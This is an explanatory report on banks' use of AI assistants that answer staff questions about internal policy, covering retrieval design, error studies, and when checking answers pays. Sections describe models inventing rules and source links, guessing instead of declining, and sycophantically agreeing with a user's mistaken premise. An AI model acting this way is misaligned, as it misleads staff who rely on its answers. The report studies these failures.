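# Organisational over-reliance on AI assistants for interpreting internal policy

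## What a policy assistant is and how it answers

A policy assistant is an AI system that answers staff questions about their organisation's rules. Several large banks now offer one to most of their employees. The questions can be as minor as whether the bank allows a relationship manager to send a client a hamper when a deal closes. The assistant answers within a few seconds, usually with a link to the document the answer is based on.

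The answer also matters to the bank and the manager's colleagues. If the client works for a government body, the hamper can look like a bribe. In the United Kingdom, section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 makes a company liable when someone acting for it bribes another person to win business, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A gifts policy is one of those procedures, so the bank has a stake in whether the manager applies it correctly. Colleagues who ask the same question next week will probably get much the same answer, right or wrong, because it comes from the same system and documents.

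### Rules, and how staff used to look them up

An internal policy is a rule that an organisation sets for its own staff, such as a limit on gifts. It differs from the law. The Bribery Act, for example, sets no value below which a gift is safe, so a bank chooses its own limit, which may be strict. A policy also differs from a procedure, which specifies the steps to follow, such as which form to use to record the gift, who signs it and where it goes.

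Each internal policy has a policy owner, the person or team with authority to write it and to say what it means. For gifts this is often the compliance department, whose job is to make sure the bank follows the law and its own rules. Ownership matters because written rules have gaps. For example, the text may not say whether a £40 lunch and a £30 bottle of wine in the same week count as one gift or two. The policy owner can decide this, and no other reading of the text, by a colleague or a machine, has the same authority.

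Before policy assistants, the manager had slower ways to find out. Reading the policy gave the actual wording, if the manager had the patience to find the right document and read it. A colleague could answer in a minute, but the answer was only as reliable as the colleague's memory. Compliance staff could give an answer they would take responsibility for, but their reply to an email took perhaps two days, and some staff preferred to guess rather than ask.

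Chris Venter, a manager at the Australian bank ANZ, complained about the amount of policy in a bank and said "these policies are changing every day", according to iTnews' *ANZ pilots chatbot for internal staff policies*. In response, ANZ piloted Polli, an early policy assistant that used Amazon's Lex service and predated today's language models.

### An invented bank

Suppose a bank has 10,000 staff, and its old gifts policy let them give a client anything worth up to £100 without approval. In 2026 the policy owner revised it, lowering the limit to £50 and requiring prior approval for any gift to a public official, whatever its value.

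In this invented case, the owner replaced the document in the bank's policy library, but nobody thought of a page that a regional team had made years earlier by pasting in the old text. That page is still online and still in the corpus, the collection of internal documents that the bank's policy assistant searches. The manager's hamper costs £75, which is fine under the old text but needs approval under the new one.

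### From documents to an answer

Policy assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation. The system first finds relevant passages in the organisation's documents, then a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) uses them to write an answer. This appeals to employers because when a rule changes, they can update the documents without retraining the model, and the answers should change too.

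Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (Chong, 2026) gives the settings of a working system that answers questions on HR, procurement and travel policy. Each passage is 512 tokens long, or about 380 words, since a token is a word or a piece of one. Neighbouring passages share 64 tokens, which makes it less likely that a cut will split an idea, and each passage carries the headings above it as a label.

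Cutting documents into passages can separate a rule from its conditions and exceptions, which a policy often states further down. In the invented bank, the passage with the £50 limit might end just before the sentence about public officials. To address this, Chong also matched the question against section headings and gave the model whole pages from the sections that matched. On 24 test questions, each put to two models, the average completeness score rose from 3.50 to 3.90 out of 5 and the average accuracy score from 3.65 to 3.83. An AI evaluator scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer that a person had checked. The gains were modest and the corpus had only eight documents, but completeness improved more than accuracy, as one would expect from giving the model more of each rule.

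Next, a second model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The lists in Chong's system have 768 numbers each. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists, even where they share few words, so a question about a "hamper" can find a rule about "gifts and hospitality". The system stores these vectors, and when a question arrives it makes a vector of that as well. It then scores each passage by cosine similarity:

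$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Searching by meaning alone can miss an exact term, such as a form number, so Chong's system also runs a keyword search that favours passages containing the question's rarer words. Another model then reads the question with each of the best candidates and gives them their final ranking. The number of passages sent to the language model varies. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) describes Alban, a company assistant that rewords the user's question, compares it with the stored passages and sends the 15 closest to the language model.

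The invented bank's two gift rules are nearly the same sentence, with £50 in one and £100 in the other, so their vectors are nearly the same. Both will score well against the manager's question, and a small difference in wording may decide which ranks first. The score measures resemblance to the question and does not take into account a page's date or its author's authority.

Some systems have no single store of vectors. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the financial data company Bloomberg that sends each question to the separate search engines of the firm's wikis, policy manuals and technical documentation, then combines the results. This makes it easy to add a source, but the results can mix the official manual with wiki pages that anyone might have edited.

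The language model then receives the question, the retrieved text and a set of instructions. For its first version, a month-long pilot, Bloomberg instructed the model to answer only from the documents provided and to put a reference after each relevant sentence. If the documents could not support an accurate answer, the model was to reply "Not sufficient information to answer" and add nothing. Such instructions make a good answer more likely, but they are only text in the model's input, and the model can fail to follow them.

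A careful reader would use the source links to check the answer. In the pilot, the model wrote the web addresses itself as part of its text, and some of them belonged to no document that the search had returned. Kabra and colleagues therefore had the model first copy out relevant passages word for word. An ordinary program compares each passage with its supposed source in runs of five words, and keeps the passage whole if more than 70% of those runs match. It trims passages that match only in part. If nothing matches, it checks the other retrieved documents and drops the passage if it finds no good match. The model then writes an answer from the remaining passages, and clicking a link takes the reader to the highlighted words in the source. These changes raised the average wait from about 10 seconds to about 12.

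That seems worth the two seconds. The check confirms that the words appear in a document, but not that the document is in force. At the invented bank, the £100 sentence would pass because it does appear on the regional team's page.

### Facts the system needs to be given

A compliance officer who hears the hamper question already knows that the policy changed this year, that the manager works in a region with its own limits, and that the client's employer is state-owned. A policy assistant has only the question, the corpus and whatever else its builders provide.

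The most obvious gap is in identifying which version of a policy is in force. Builders can partly close it by storing a date, a status and an owner with every passage and telling the system to discard passages the policy owner has replaced, but somebody has to supply those labels and keep them accurate. Alban's passages, for instance, carry a title and a page number, which would not separate an old rule from a new one unless the title included a year. Researchers have tested this problem less than its importance to employers would suggest. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a public test of how well such systems handle a company's internal knowledge, has 500 questions over 500,000 artificial documents but leaves questions that ask for the latest document on a subject to future work. It also omits questions about employees' responsibilities, the kind someone would ask to find a policy owner.

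The correct answer also depends on who is asking, because rules vary by country, grade and business line. A system without the asker's profile may give someone in Singapore the rule for London. Employers can fix this because they already hold the information. In its announcement of an agreement with the British bank Barclays, Microsoft describes a staff search that takes account of location and the user's profile.

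The facts of the case are harder to get. The manager at the invented bank typed "a client" and a price, and did not think to mention that the client sits on a city council. Someone in compliance would probably ask about the client. Builders can tell an assistant to ask too, but the Bloomberg pilot's instructions provided only for an answer or a statement that the documents did not contain one.

### Policy assistants at banks

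Citi Assist, a clear example of a policy assistant at a large bank, searches Citigroup's policies and procedures across HR, risk, compliance and finance. In *Citigroup rolls out artificial intelligence tools for employees in eight countries*, Bautzer reported its launch for Reuters in December 2024, when about 140,000 staff got access to it and to a companion tool for summarising documents. Tim Ryan, the bank's head of technology and business enablement, told staff in a memo that it was like having "a super-smart coworker at your fingertips", though Citi Assist, like a coworker, is not the policy owner.

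Citi then widened access quickly. In 2025 it brought its AI tools to Hong Kong, where their uses included finding information in the bank's policy library, as Jino reported for Reuters. The same year it built Citi Assist into Microsoft Teams, where many staff already exchange messages, so asking the assistant took no more effort than asking a colleague. By September 2025 the tools, including Citi Assist, reached more than 175,000 staff in 80 countries and jurisdictions, according to Ryan's *Citi AI Enters 80 Markets and Counting* (2025). By the latest count, in Citi's *Introducing AI Agents* (dated 30 April 2026), 180,000 staff have access to the bank's AI tools and more than 80% of them use the tools regularly, which would be at least 144,000 people. Citi does not break the figure down by tool, so it is unclear how many of them ask about policy.

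Athena, at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, searches 13,000 internal articles to help customer service staff answer customers. Its subject is broader than internal policy, but it has the same task of finding the right passage in a large body of company text. TechInformed reported after Athena's launch in 2025 that the average search had fallen from 59 seconds to 20, and that 21,000 staff had already made more than 2.1 million searches. If every search saved the full 39 seconds, staff would have saved nearly 23,000 hours in total.

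In January 2026 Lloyds reported 20,000 users and a 66% cut in search time, in a release published by Financial IT as *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026). The fall from 59 seconds to 20 reported at launch is also a 66% cut, so this appears to be the same measurement repeated. Later in 2026 Microsoft and Lloyds announced plans for a single "colleague assistant" where every employee could find systems, information and answers.

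Other banks have gone in the same direction, with differences in what they let staff ask:

- Bank of America launched Erica for Employees in 2020 for password resets and similar technical help, and in 2023 added questions such as where to find payroll forms, according to Bank of America's *AI Adoption by BofA’s Global Workforce Improves Productivity, Client Service* (2025). By early 2026, 95% of its 213,000 employees used the assistant and calls to the internal help desk had dropped by 55%, as reported in American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*. Much of this is finding things, which is easier than interpreting a rule.
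- Barclays is giving Microsoft 365 Copilot to 100,000 staff, with an agent whose listed uses include "checking policy compliance". That comes closer to the hamper question than anything in Bank of America's list.
- b1BANK, an $8.2 billion bank in Louisiana and Texas, built its own small language model to answer questions about its policies and procedures, as McDonald (2026), in *b1BANK is getting AI into hands of employees*, reported. A bank does not have to be a giant to have one of these.

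Saving time is only one benefit of a policy assistant. An employee can ask in ordinary words without knowing what the policy is called or which department keeps it. The assistant is available at ten at night, when someone has a client breakfast the next morning. It also spares people the small embarrassment of asking compliance something they feel they should know, so some who would have guessed will now look. If the bank keeps the questions, a policy owner can see which paragraphs confuse people and rewrite them. Bloomberg's experience suggests that staff keep using a decent assistant once they have one. Kabra and colleagues followed a version with the source check for five months among more than 200 employees, and 90% kept using it. Thumbs-up ratings were 28% higher, in relative terms, than for the earlier design, though the researchers caution that other things may have contributed.

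Nearly all of these figures measure speed, use or satisfaction. None measures how often the answers are right, and a fast but wrong answer about gifts would improve all of them. Lloyds had customer support staff test Athena for accuracy before the launch, according to FStech's *Lloyds Bank accelerates digital transformation with AI knowledge hub*, but the bank has published only the search times. Citi's approach may help explain why accuracy figures are scarce. Purushotham (2026), in *Citi AI Summit 2026*, recounts that the bank decided early on that waiting for perfect metrics could slow progress, so it chose to deploy the tools and refine the controls at the same time.

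The only accuracy figure from a bank that directly concerns staff questions also comes from Lloyds. In a January 2026 release, Lloyds reported that its AI HR assistant correctly resolves around 90% of HR queries on first contact. It does not explain who judged the answers or what counted as correct. It also does not give the rate for the people who used to answer those queries, so the assistant could be more or less accurate than they were.

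That number also may not apply to the gifts policy. In one of Chong's experiments, answers to simple questions averaged 4.98 out of 5, while answers that had to draw on several sections of a document averaged 3.58. The experiment used only two questions of each kind, repeated under 60 settings, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is what we would expect from how these assistants work. "How many days of leave do I get?" may need only one passage, while the question about the hamper needs the limit, the exception for public officials and the date of the revision.

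While building an AI assistant for its staff, the Canadian bank CIBC found that some language models struggled to give specific responses with complete accuracy when the task required it. The bank therefore excluded any use that depended on strict word-for-word instructions.

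## How an answer about an internal rule goes wrong

CIBC's exclusion would make sense for much of a gifts policy, where a lot depends on the exact wording. But the wording doesn't settle some questions about gifts, even when a model repeats it accurately. Staff ask the same assistant both kinds of question, and the answers go wrong in different ways.

### Reading the rule and deciding the case

Some questions about a policy can be answered by reading it. At the invented bank, the current policy limits a gift to a client to £50, and anyone who opens the document can check this. Suppose instead that the manager wants to give £60 to a charity in the client's name. The policy covers "any gift to a client" and does not mention charities, so its wording does not settle whether the donation counts as a gift to the client. At a bank, the policy owner has to decide.

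The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this gap in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and wrote that in those "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

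In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the later book *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". Better drafting can reduce but not remove it, because people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in cases they never imagined. Whoever wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars but never weighed quiet against a child's electric toy car, so a careful reader will find no decision on that point in the rule.

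Rules can be vague, but most questions about a gifts policy probably have plain answers, or a policy assistant would be of little use. Hart made a similar point about law. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart wanted to answer the legal realists, who he thought had studied so many difficult appeal cases that they underestimated how often law gives a plain answer.

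In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied to Hart that even the core of a rule depends on what the rule is for. His example was a working military truck that some patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is ordinarily called a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. A similar case at the invented bank might be a £70 wreath for a client's funeral. The wreath is over the limit, but it is hard to believe the policy owner meant to stop it.

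The disagreement affects when an assistant should pass a question on. If Hart is right, it should do so when the policy's wording doesn't settle the question, and if Fuller is right, also when the wording is clear but the result is odd. Fuller's condition is much harder to build in because nothing in the text marks those cases. Schauer's *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011) disputes Hart's further claim that law must have an open texture beyond that of its language, but the open texture of ordinary language is enough to cause problems for a gifts policy.

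A language model uses the same confident tone whether it is restating a policy or interpreting it, so a manager cannot tell from the tone which kind of answer they have received. For example, "Gifts to clients may not exceed £50" restates the policy, while "A donation in the client's name counts as a gift, so the £50 limit applies" settles a point that the policy owner has never considered. The model can link both answers to the same real sentence in the policy, but that sentence does not establish whether a donation counts as a gift.

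Judges have run into the same problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, an American judge who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". This assumes that the word has one correct reading and that a capable model can supply it. Much of the criticism has focused on the model's ability, but for a bank the first assumption matters at least as much. A better model will misread the gifts policy less often, but it will have no more authority than the old one to decide about donations.

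This also limits what anyone can measure. Testing requires an answer key, so the error rates below come almost entirely from questions with known answers.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to get commercial products that search a body of rules and write an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study from Stanford and Yale, tested three of them: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. It tested the products as they were in spring 2024, so the results don't show how the companies' current products perform. LexisNexis was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

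The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a mistaken premise. Researchers with legal training graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without a source as incomplete.

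| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI is the most instructive example for a bank because it searched only articles that the company's own lawyers had written, much as a cautious bank might limit its assistant to approved policies. This restriction did not prevent hallucinations. The narrow corpus led to many non-answers, and nearly half of the complete answers the tool did give were hallucinations.

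The rates do not carry over to a bank, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and warn that their figures do not estimate how often lawyers meet errors in ordinary use. The causes they found are more useful. An answer could have several causes, and for Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of hallucinations and inapplicable sources (from the wrong place or court, or out of date) to 38%. On Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about text that the search had found, at 61%. Since two products doing the same job failed mostly at different steps, a bank may learn little about where its own assistant is weak from another bank's experience.

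### Errors that begin in the search

At the invented bank, the manager asks about the £75 hamper and the search ranks the forgotten regional page first. The model writes that gifts up to £100 need no approval, which accurately summarises a rule that no longer exists. The linked page contains exactly that sentence, so a reader who opens it can catch the error only by noticing that the page is old or sits outside the policy library.

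In one trial query, Ask Practical Law AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for American abortion cases, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it. Some readers would notice the error because one of the articles the tool cited had "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Company documents make this mistake easy. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* measured how closely each document resembled its ten nearest neighbours, using the cosine similarity that many search systems use. The average was 0.83 for records from Onyx, the software company behind the test, and 0.69 for a collection of web documents. The right passage in a company's files therefore tends to have others that closely resemble it, as the £50 rule does at the invented bank.

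*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) indicates how much version labels help. Shams created 80 artificial company policies, each with a current and a superseded version, and tested each policy with three differently worded questions. A search that used each document's status and year ranked the right document first for 89.6% of questions. Without that information the figure was 48.3%, about the same as choosing at random between the two versions. When Shams corrupted the labels, the full search's figure was 55.4%. The search relied mainly on matching words, so a system based on meaning might do somewhat better or worse, but it would still have to distinguish between two nearly identical texts.

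Shams also ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same questions with the current version missing from the search. As expected, none of the 4,320 runs produced a correct answer, but only 24 produced a wrong answer backed by a retrieved document. Typically, the models gave no usable answer, which is much better than confidently answering £100. However, the documents in this test included information about their status, which probably discouraged the models from relying on them, and the regional page at the invented bank has no such information.

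*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes test documents that are closer to that page. They are six months to three years old, read as authoritative for their time and have no label such as "archived". Sorting by date would help with these, but it would fail when the newest text is wrong. The test corpus in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has four successive versions of each policy and, for some policies, a "rumour", which is a recent Slack message with a wrong figure in it. An assistant that always preferred the newest text would use that figure.

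The search is again at fault when it returns a rule for the wrong country or grade, such as when a manager in the invented bank's Singapore office receives London's limit. The link helps even less than before because it opens a current, official document. Only the line stating whom the policy covers would reveal the problem, and that line is probably on the first page, far from the highlighted sentence.

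In the closest test, Shams supplied documents from the wrong user's session, and 78% of runs gave a wrong answer that the retrieved text supported, such as 30 days instead of 45. The models had almost always avoided repeating outdated rules, but they readily repeated rules from the wrong context. One question appeared word for word in two departments with different correct answers, so the models could not have worked out which answer to give from the question alone.

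The search may also return both documents, with their conflicting gift limits. The model then has to choose between them, but it may instead blend them into something like "£50, or £100 in some regions", which was never anyone's rule. The conflict comes from the search, and the model mishandles it when writing the answer. If the answer linked to both documents, a reader who opened both would see the problem, but a link to only the one the model chose would hide it.

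In Shams's test, models succeeded in about 90% of runs with conflicting documents, roughly the same as without them. But the documents again came labelled with their status, and the prompts also gave each document's answer in a separate data field, which made the task easier than reading a policy. Choosing between sources is harder when it requires knowing which one outranks the other. In the Stanford study, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. A bank has its own ranking, in which the policy owner's text outranks a team's summary of it, and the assistant will not have that ranking unless someone builds it in.

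### Errors in the writing

The manager now asks about a £40 bottle of wine for the client who sits on the city council. The assistant replies that gifts up to £50 need no approval. That is correct for most clients, but the invented policy requires approval for a gift of any value to a public official.

The system may have lost the exception when it split the policy into passages, or its search may have missed it. The model may also have received the exception and left it out. In each case everything in the answer matches the policy, so a program that checks quotations will pass it. A manager who follows a link to the full policy could find the exception by reading on, but is less likely to read on if the link jumps to the highlighted £50 sentence.

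In a close parallel from the Stanford study, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern American states. Its source gave that as the general federal law but added that the Fifth Circuit's appeal court had struck the law down.

Even the best AI models still make mistakes on long documents with exceptions. In September 2026, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for GDP.pdf, a test built on 100 professional documents. Answers may depend on tables, footnotes and exclusions, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion that experts set. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did so on 33.2% of tasks.

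The low pass rate sounds worse than it is, because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. The test has 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task if each document has one task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of tasks. Still, an answer about gifts that gives the right limit but doesn't mention public officials is a failure, and partial credit would hide it.

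**A rule that does not exist.** Suppose the manager asks how long to keep the record of a gift, and the example policy does not say. The assistant replies "six years", a plausible period for a bank to choose. The error occurs when the assistant writes its answer, after the search has failed to find one. A link to the source exposes this error better than the others, because a reader who opens it will not find the sentence. A program that compares quotations, such as Bloomberg's, should not find it either.

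An invented sentence is more dangerous when it has no link. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat points from overruled cases without citing the cases, and suspected that the system was removing citations to cases marked as bad law but keeping the claims. An unlinked sentence in an answer full of links therefore deserves extra suspicion.

A system can also give a negative answer when the documents don't address the question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that was asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The documents could not answer the question, but the system replied that the company had raised nothing. The equivalent at the invented bank would be "there is no requirement to keep a record". Readers cannot easily disprove that by following a link, because they would have to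 search the whole corpus to be sure.

Whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question is worth checking separately from whether the answer was correct. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) uses a model to judge whether the text was sufficient, and sorts answers into correct, wrong and declined. If the answer was wrong but the text was sufficient, the model misread it. When the text was insufficient, the model should have declined to answer, since even a more capable model could not have found the answer there.

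Builders can make an assistant more likely to decline when it should. In a small experiment with one model and 72 cases, Shams added controls that let the system abstain, reject bad evidence or search again. The number of cases it handled safely, by answering correctly or declining when it should, rose from 36 to 72, while the number of correct answers fell from 25 to 24. The whole gain therefore came from appropriate refusals, which an ordinary accuracy score would have missed.

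Models differ a great deal in this respect when they have no documents to lean on. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It does not test internal policy, but it does measure how often a model guesses when it does not know. The "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model got right and looks at the rest:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

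When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best models now know far more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest share of correct answers, 79%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. It therefore guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

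Answering accurately and declining to guess are evidently separate abilities. A model with retrieved policies in its input may guess less often, or differently, than these figures suggest. But a bank that chose a model on accuracy alone could get one that rarely declines to answer when it lacks the information.

### Errors that begin with the question

A busy manager might naturally ask, "The £75 hamper is fine because it's under £100, right?" This wording can affect both the search and the answer. Mentioning £100 makes the question slightly more similar to the old page, so the search may favour that page. The model may then agree with the manager, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The link in the answer opens the old page, which seems to confirm what the manager already thought.

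The evidence on whether AI tools go along with a user's mistaken premise is fairly reassuring. In the Stanford study, the tools were most accurate on questions with a mistaken premise, and sycophancy contributed to no more than 6% of any tool's hallucinations. However, the study had only 22 such questions, and the tools could often find law that contradicted the premise, whereas the search at the invented bank can find a page that supports it.

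An answer can also change when the manager asks the same thing in different words. "Can I send a client a hamper?" and "What is the approval threshold for hospitality?" have different vectors and may retrieve different passages. Even identical questions can get different answers, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. A source link would not reveal this to a single user, who sees one complete answer with one plausible source, so two colleagues would have to compare their answers to notice it.

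Questions of judgement are probably the most likely to get different answers depending on their wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that models' readings of legal language are highly sensitive to how a question is phrased. Wording is less likely to change the answer when the policy states it explicitly, as with the £50 limit. The policy does not say whether a charity donation is a gift, so a manager who asks "Is it all right to donate?" and one who asks "Does a donation breach the limit?" may get opposite answers.

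Asking once is therefore a poor test. A policy owner may ask the hamper question, see £50 and conclude that the assistant knows the rule, but the next person may ask about a Christmas basket and get a different answer.

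## When relying on the assistant becomes over-reliance

Staff at the invented bank will get some wrong answers however well the builders do their work, so a lot depends on which answers they act on. Reliance means acting on the assistant's answer. Over-reliance means acting on a wrong answer when a reasonable check would have shown that it was wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an answer that was right. Each mistake has its own rate:

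$$\text{over-reliance rate}=P(\text{follow}\mid\text{answer wrong})$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate}=P(\text{reject}\mid\text{answer right})$$

The bar means "given that", so the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that staff follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject.

A bank that knows only how often staff follow the assistant cannot work out either rate. Suppose three branches of the invented bank each receive 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and each acts on 90 of the 100.

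| Invented branch | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share followed | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bristol | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Cardiff | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 11% |

A usage report would show the same 90% follow rate for all three groups, even though the Leeds staff catch every error, the Cardiff staff catch none, and the Bristol staff follow nine answers in ten whether they are right or wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a starker example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, yet their final decisions could be 100% or only 33.3% correct.

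Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that eight of the 22 studies they reviewed still reported how often people agreed with an AI. They point out that this measure does not show whether people were right to agree. Calculating the two rates requires marking a sample of answers as right or wrong and then finding out what staff did with them. The figures banks have published on use and speed cannot provide this information.

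What each percentage is a share of also matters. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, people missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The second figure is not a share of the times the AI was wrong. This measure works when everyone answers before seeing the AI's suggestion, but the manager with the hamper is asking because they have no answer to start with.

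The over-reliance rate also includes some people who did nothing unreasonable. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual definition for combining two problems. They define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a perfectly rational person would in cases where the person and the AI disagree. They separate this from discrimination loss, where someone follows the AI about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. The Bristol staff are a rough example of discrimination loss. They follow 90% of answers and 90% of answers are right, but they follow some wrong answers and reject some right ones. They need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and telling them to trust the assistant less would not help much.

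A manager who follows a wrong answer has not over-relied on the assistant if no reasonable check could have exposed the error. The measured rate is therefore an upper limit on over-reliance as defined here. How far the true rate falls below it depends on how much time and effort a check would have taken and what it would have found.

### Trust, automation bias and delegation

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. People's reliance on an assistant often doesn't match their trust in it. A manager who thinks poorly of the assistant may follow it anyway because a client breakfast is at eight the next morning, while one who thinks highly of it may still open the policy. A staff survey of trust in the assistant is therefore weak evidence of whether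 staff over-rely on it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation misses. It is one cause of over-reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes others, including lack of time, frictionless interfaces and organisations that treat an AI system as authoritative. A bank could easily treat its assistant as authoritative without meaning to, perhaps just by comparing it to "a super-smart coworker", as Citi's launch memo did.

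Following an answer without checking it can also be legitimate delegation. Suppose the manager asks where to find the gift form and clicks the link the assistant gives. If the link is wrong, they will notice at once and lose a minute, so checking first would be pointless. Delegation stops being sensible when the likelihood and harm of an error together justify a check.

### When checking pays

A check pays when

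$$p\times d\times L>c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose the invented bank's assistant is wrong 2% of the time. Checking an answer finds 80% of errors and costs £4, or about six minutes for someone paid £40 an hour. If *L* is the cost of an error that nobody catches, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × *L* on average, which is more than £4 when *L* is more than £250. Using the wrong form for a gift probably costs less than that to put right, but an unapproved gift to a public official could cost far more.

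The type of check matters as much as the assistant's accuracy. Clicking the source link might take 45 seconds and cost 50p, but in the hamper case the link opens the forgotten regional page, which supports the wrong answer. If clicking links reveals only 5% of errors, it is worth doing only when the potential loss exceeds £500. The £4 check costs eight times as much but is worth doing once the potential loss exceeds £250.

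People can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute is worth a little less than the one before. Let *κ* be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to fix it, and *L* the minutes that a missed error costs. Checking pays only if the error rate is above

$$p^{\dagger}=\frac{\kappa}{L-R}$$

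and the best time to spend on it is *κ* ln(*p*/*p*†). In Lijo's example an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if missed, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

Someone who checks for the best length of time misses an error with probability *p*†/*p*. The share of answers that are wrong and get through is therefore *p* × *p*†/*p*, which equals *p*† however good or bad the assistant is. Improving the assistant saves this person time, but just as many errors get through until the assistant is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

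Overestimating an assistant's accuracy wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, when the assistant's error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who thinks the assistant is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes a task. After counting the time later lost to missed errors, that misjudgement wastes 33.5 minutes, while being ten times too suspicious wastes about 7. These results come from a model whose predictions Lijo has tested only on AI reviewers, but they support caution when the error rate is unknown.

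Often nobody checks how accurate the assistant is. By the formula Lijo uses, a hypothetical bank that checked 149 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes could claim with 95% confidence that its assistant is wrong no more than 2% of the time. It would need another sample for a different kind of question.

The person who decides whether to check may not bear the loss from an error. Lijo writes that the cost of a missed error falls on "someone, often someone else". Suppose an employee of the invented bank bears a tenth of any loss, through a reprimand or a smaller bonus, but all of the £4 cost of the effort of checking. Checking is then worthwhile for the employee only when the loss exceeds £2,500.

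When the possible loss is between £250 and £2,500, the bank would want the check but the employee has good reason to skip it. If the loss would be £1,000, a check prevents £16 of expected loss, of which the employee would have borne only £1.60. If staff ask 10,000 such questions a year and never check, the bank is £120,000 worse off after allowing for the time they saved.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result in a fuller model. The worker and the institution each weigh success against effort, but they gain and lose different amounts, so handing a task to an AI without checking its work can benefit the worker and harm the institution. This can happen even though nobody in the model has automation bias or is mistaken about the AI. Small differences in how well people check can determine whether they check carefully or not at all. A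 more accurate AI can also make some workers less valuable to the institution because they delegate too much.

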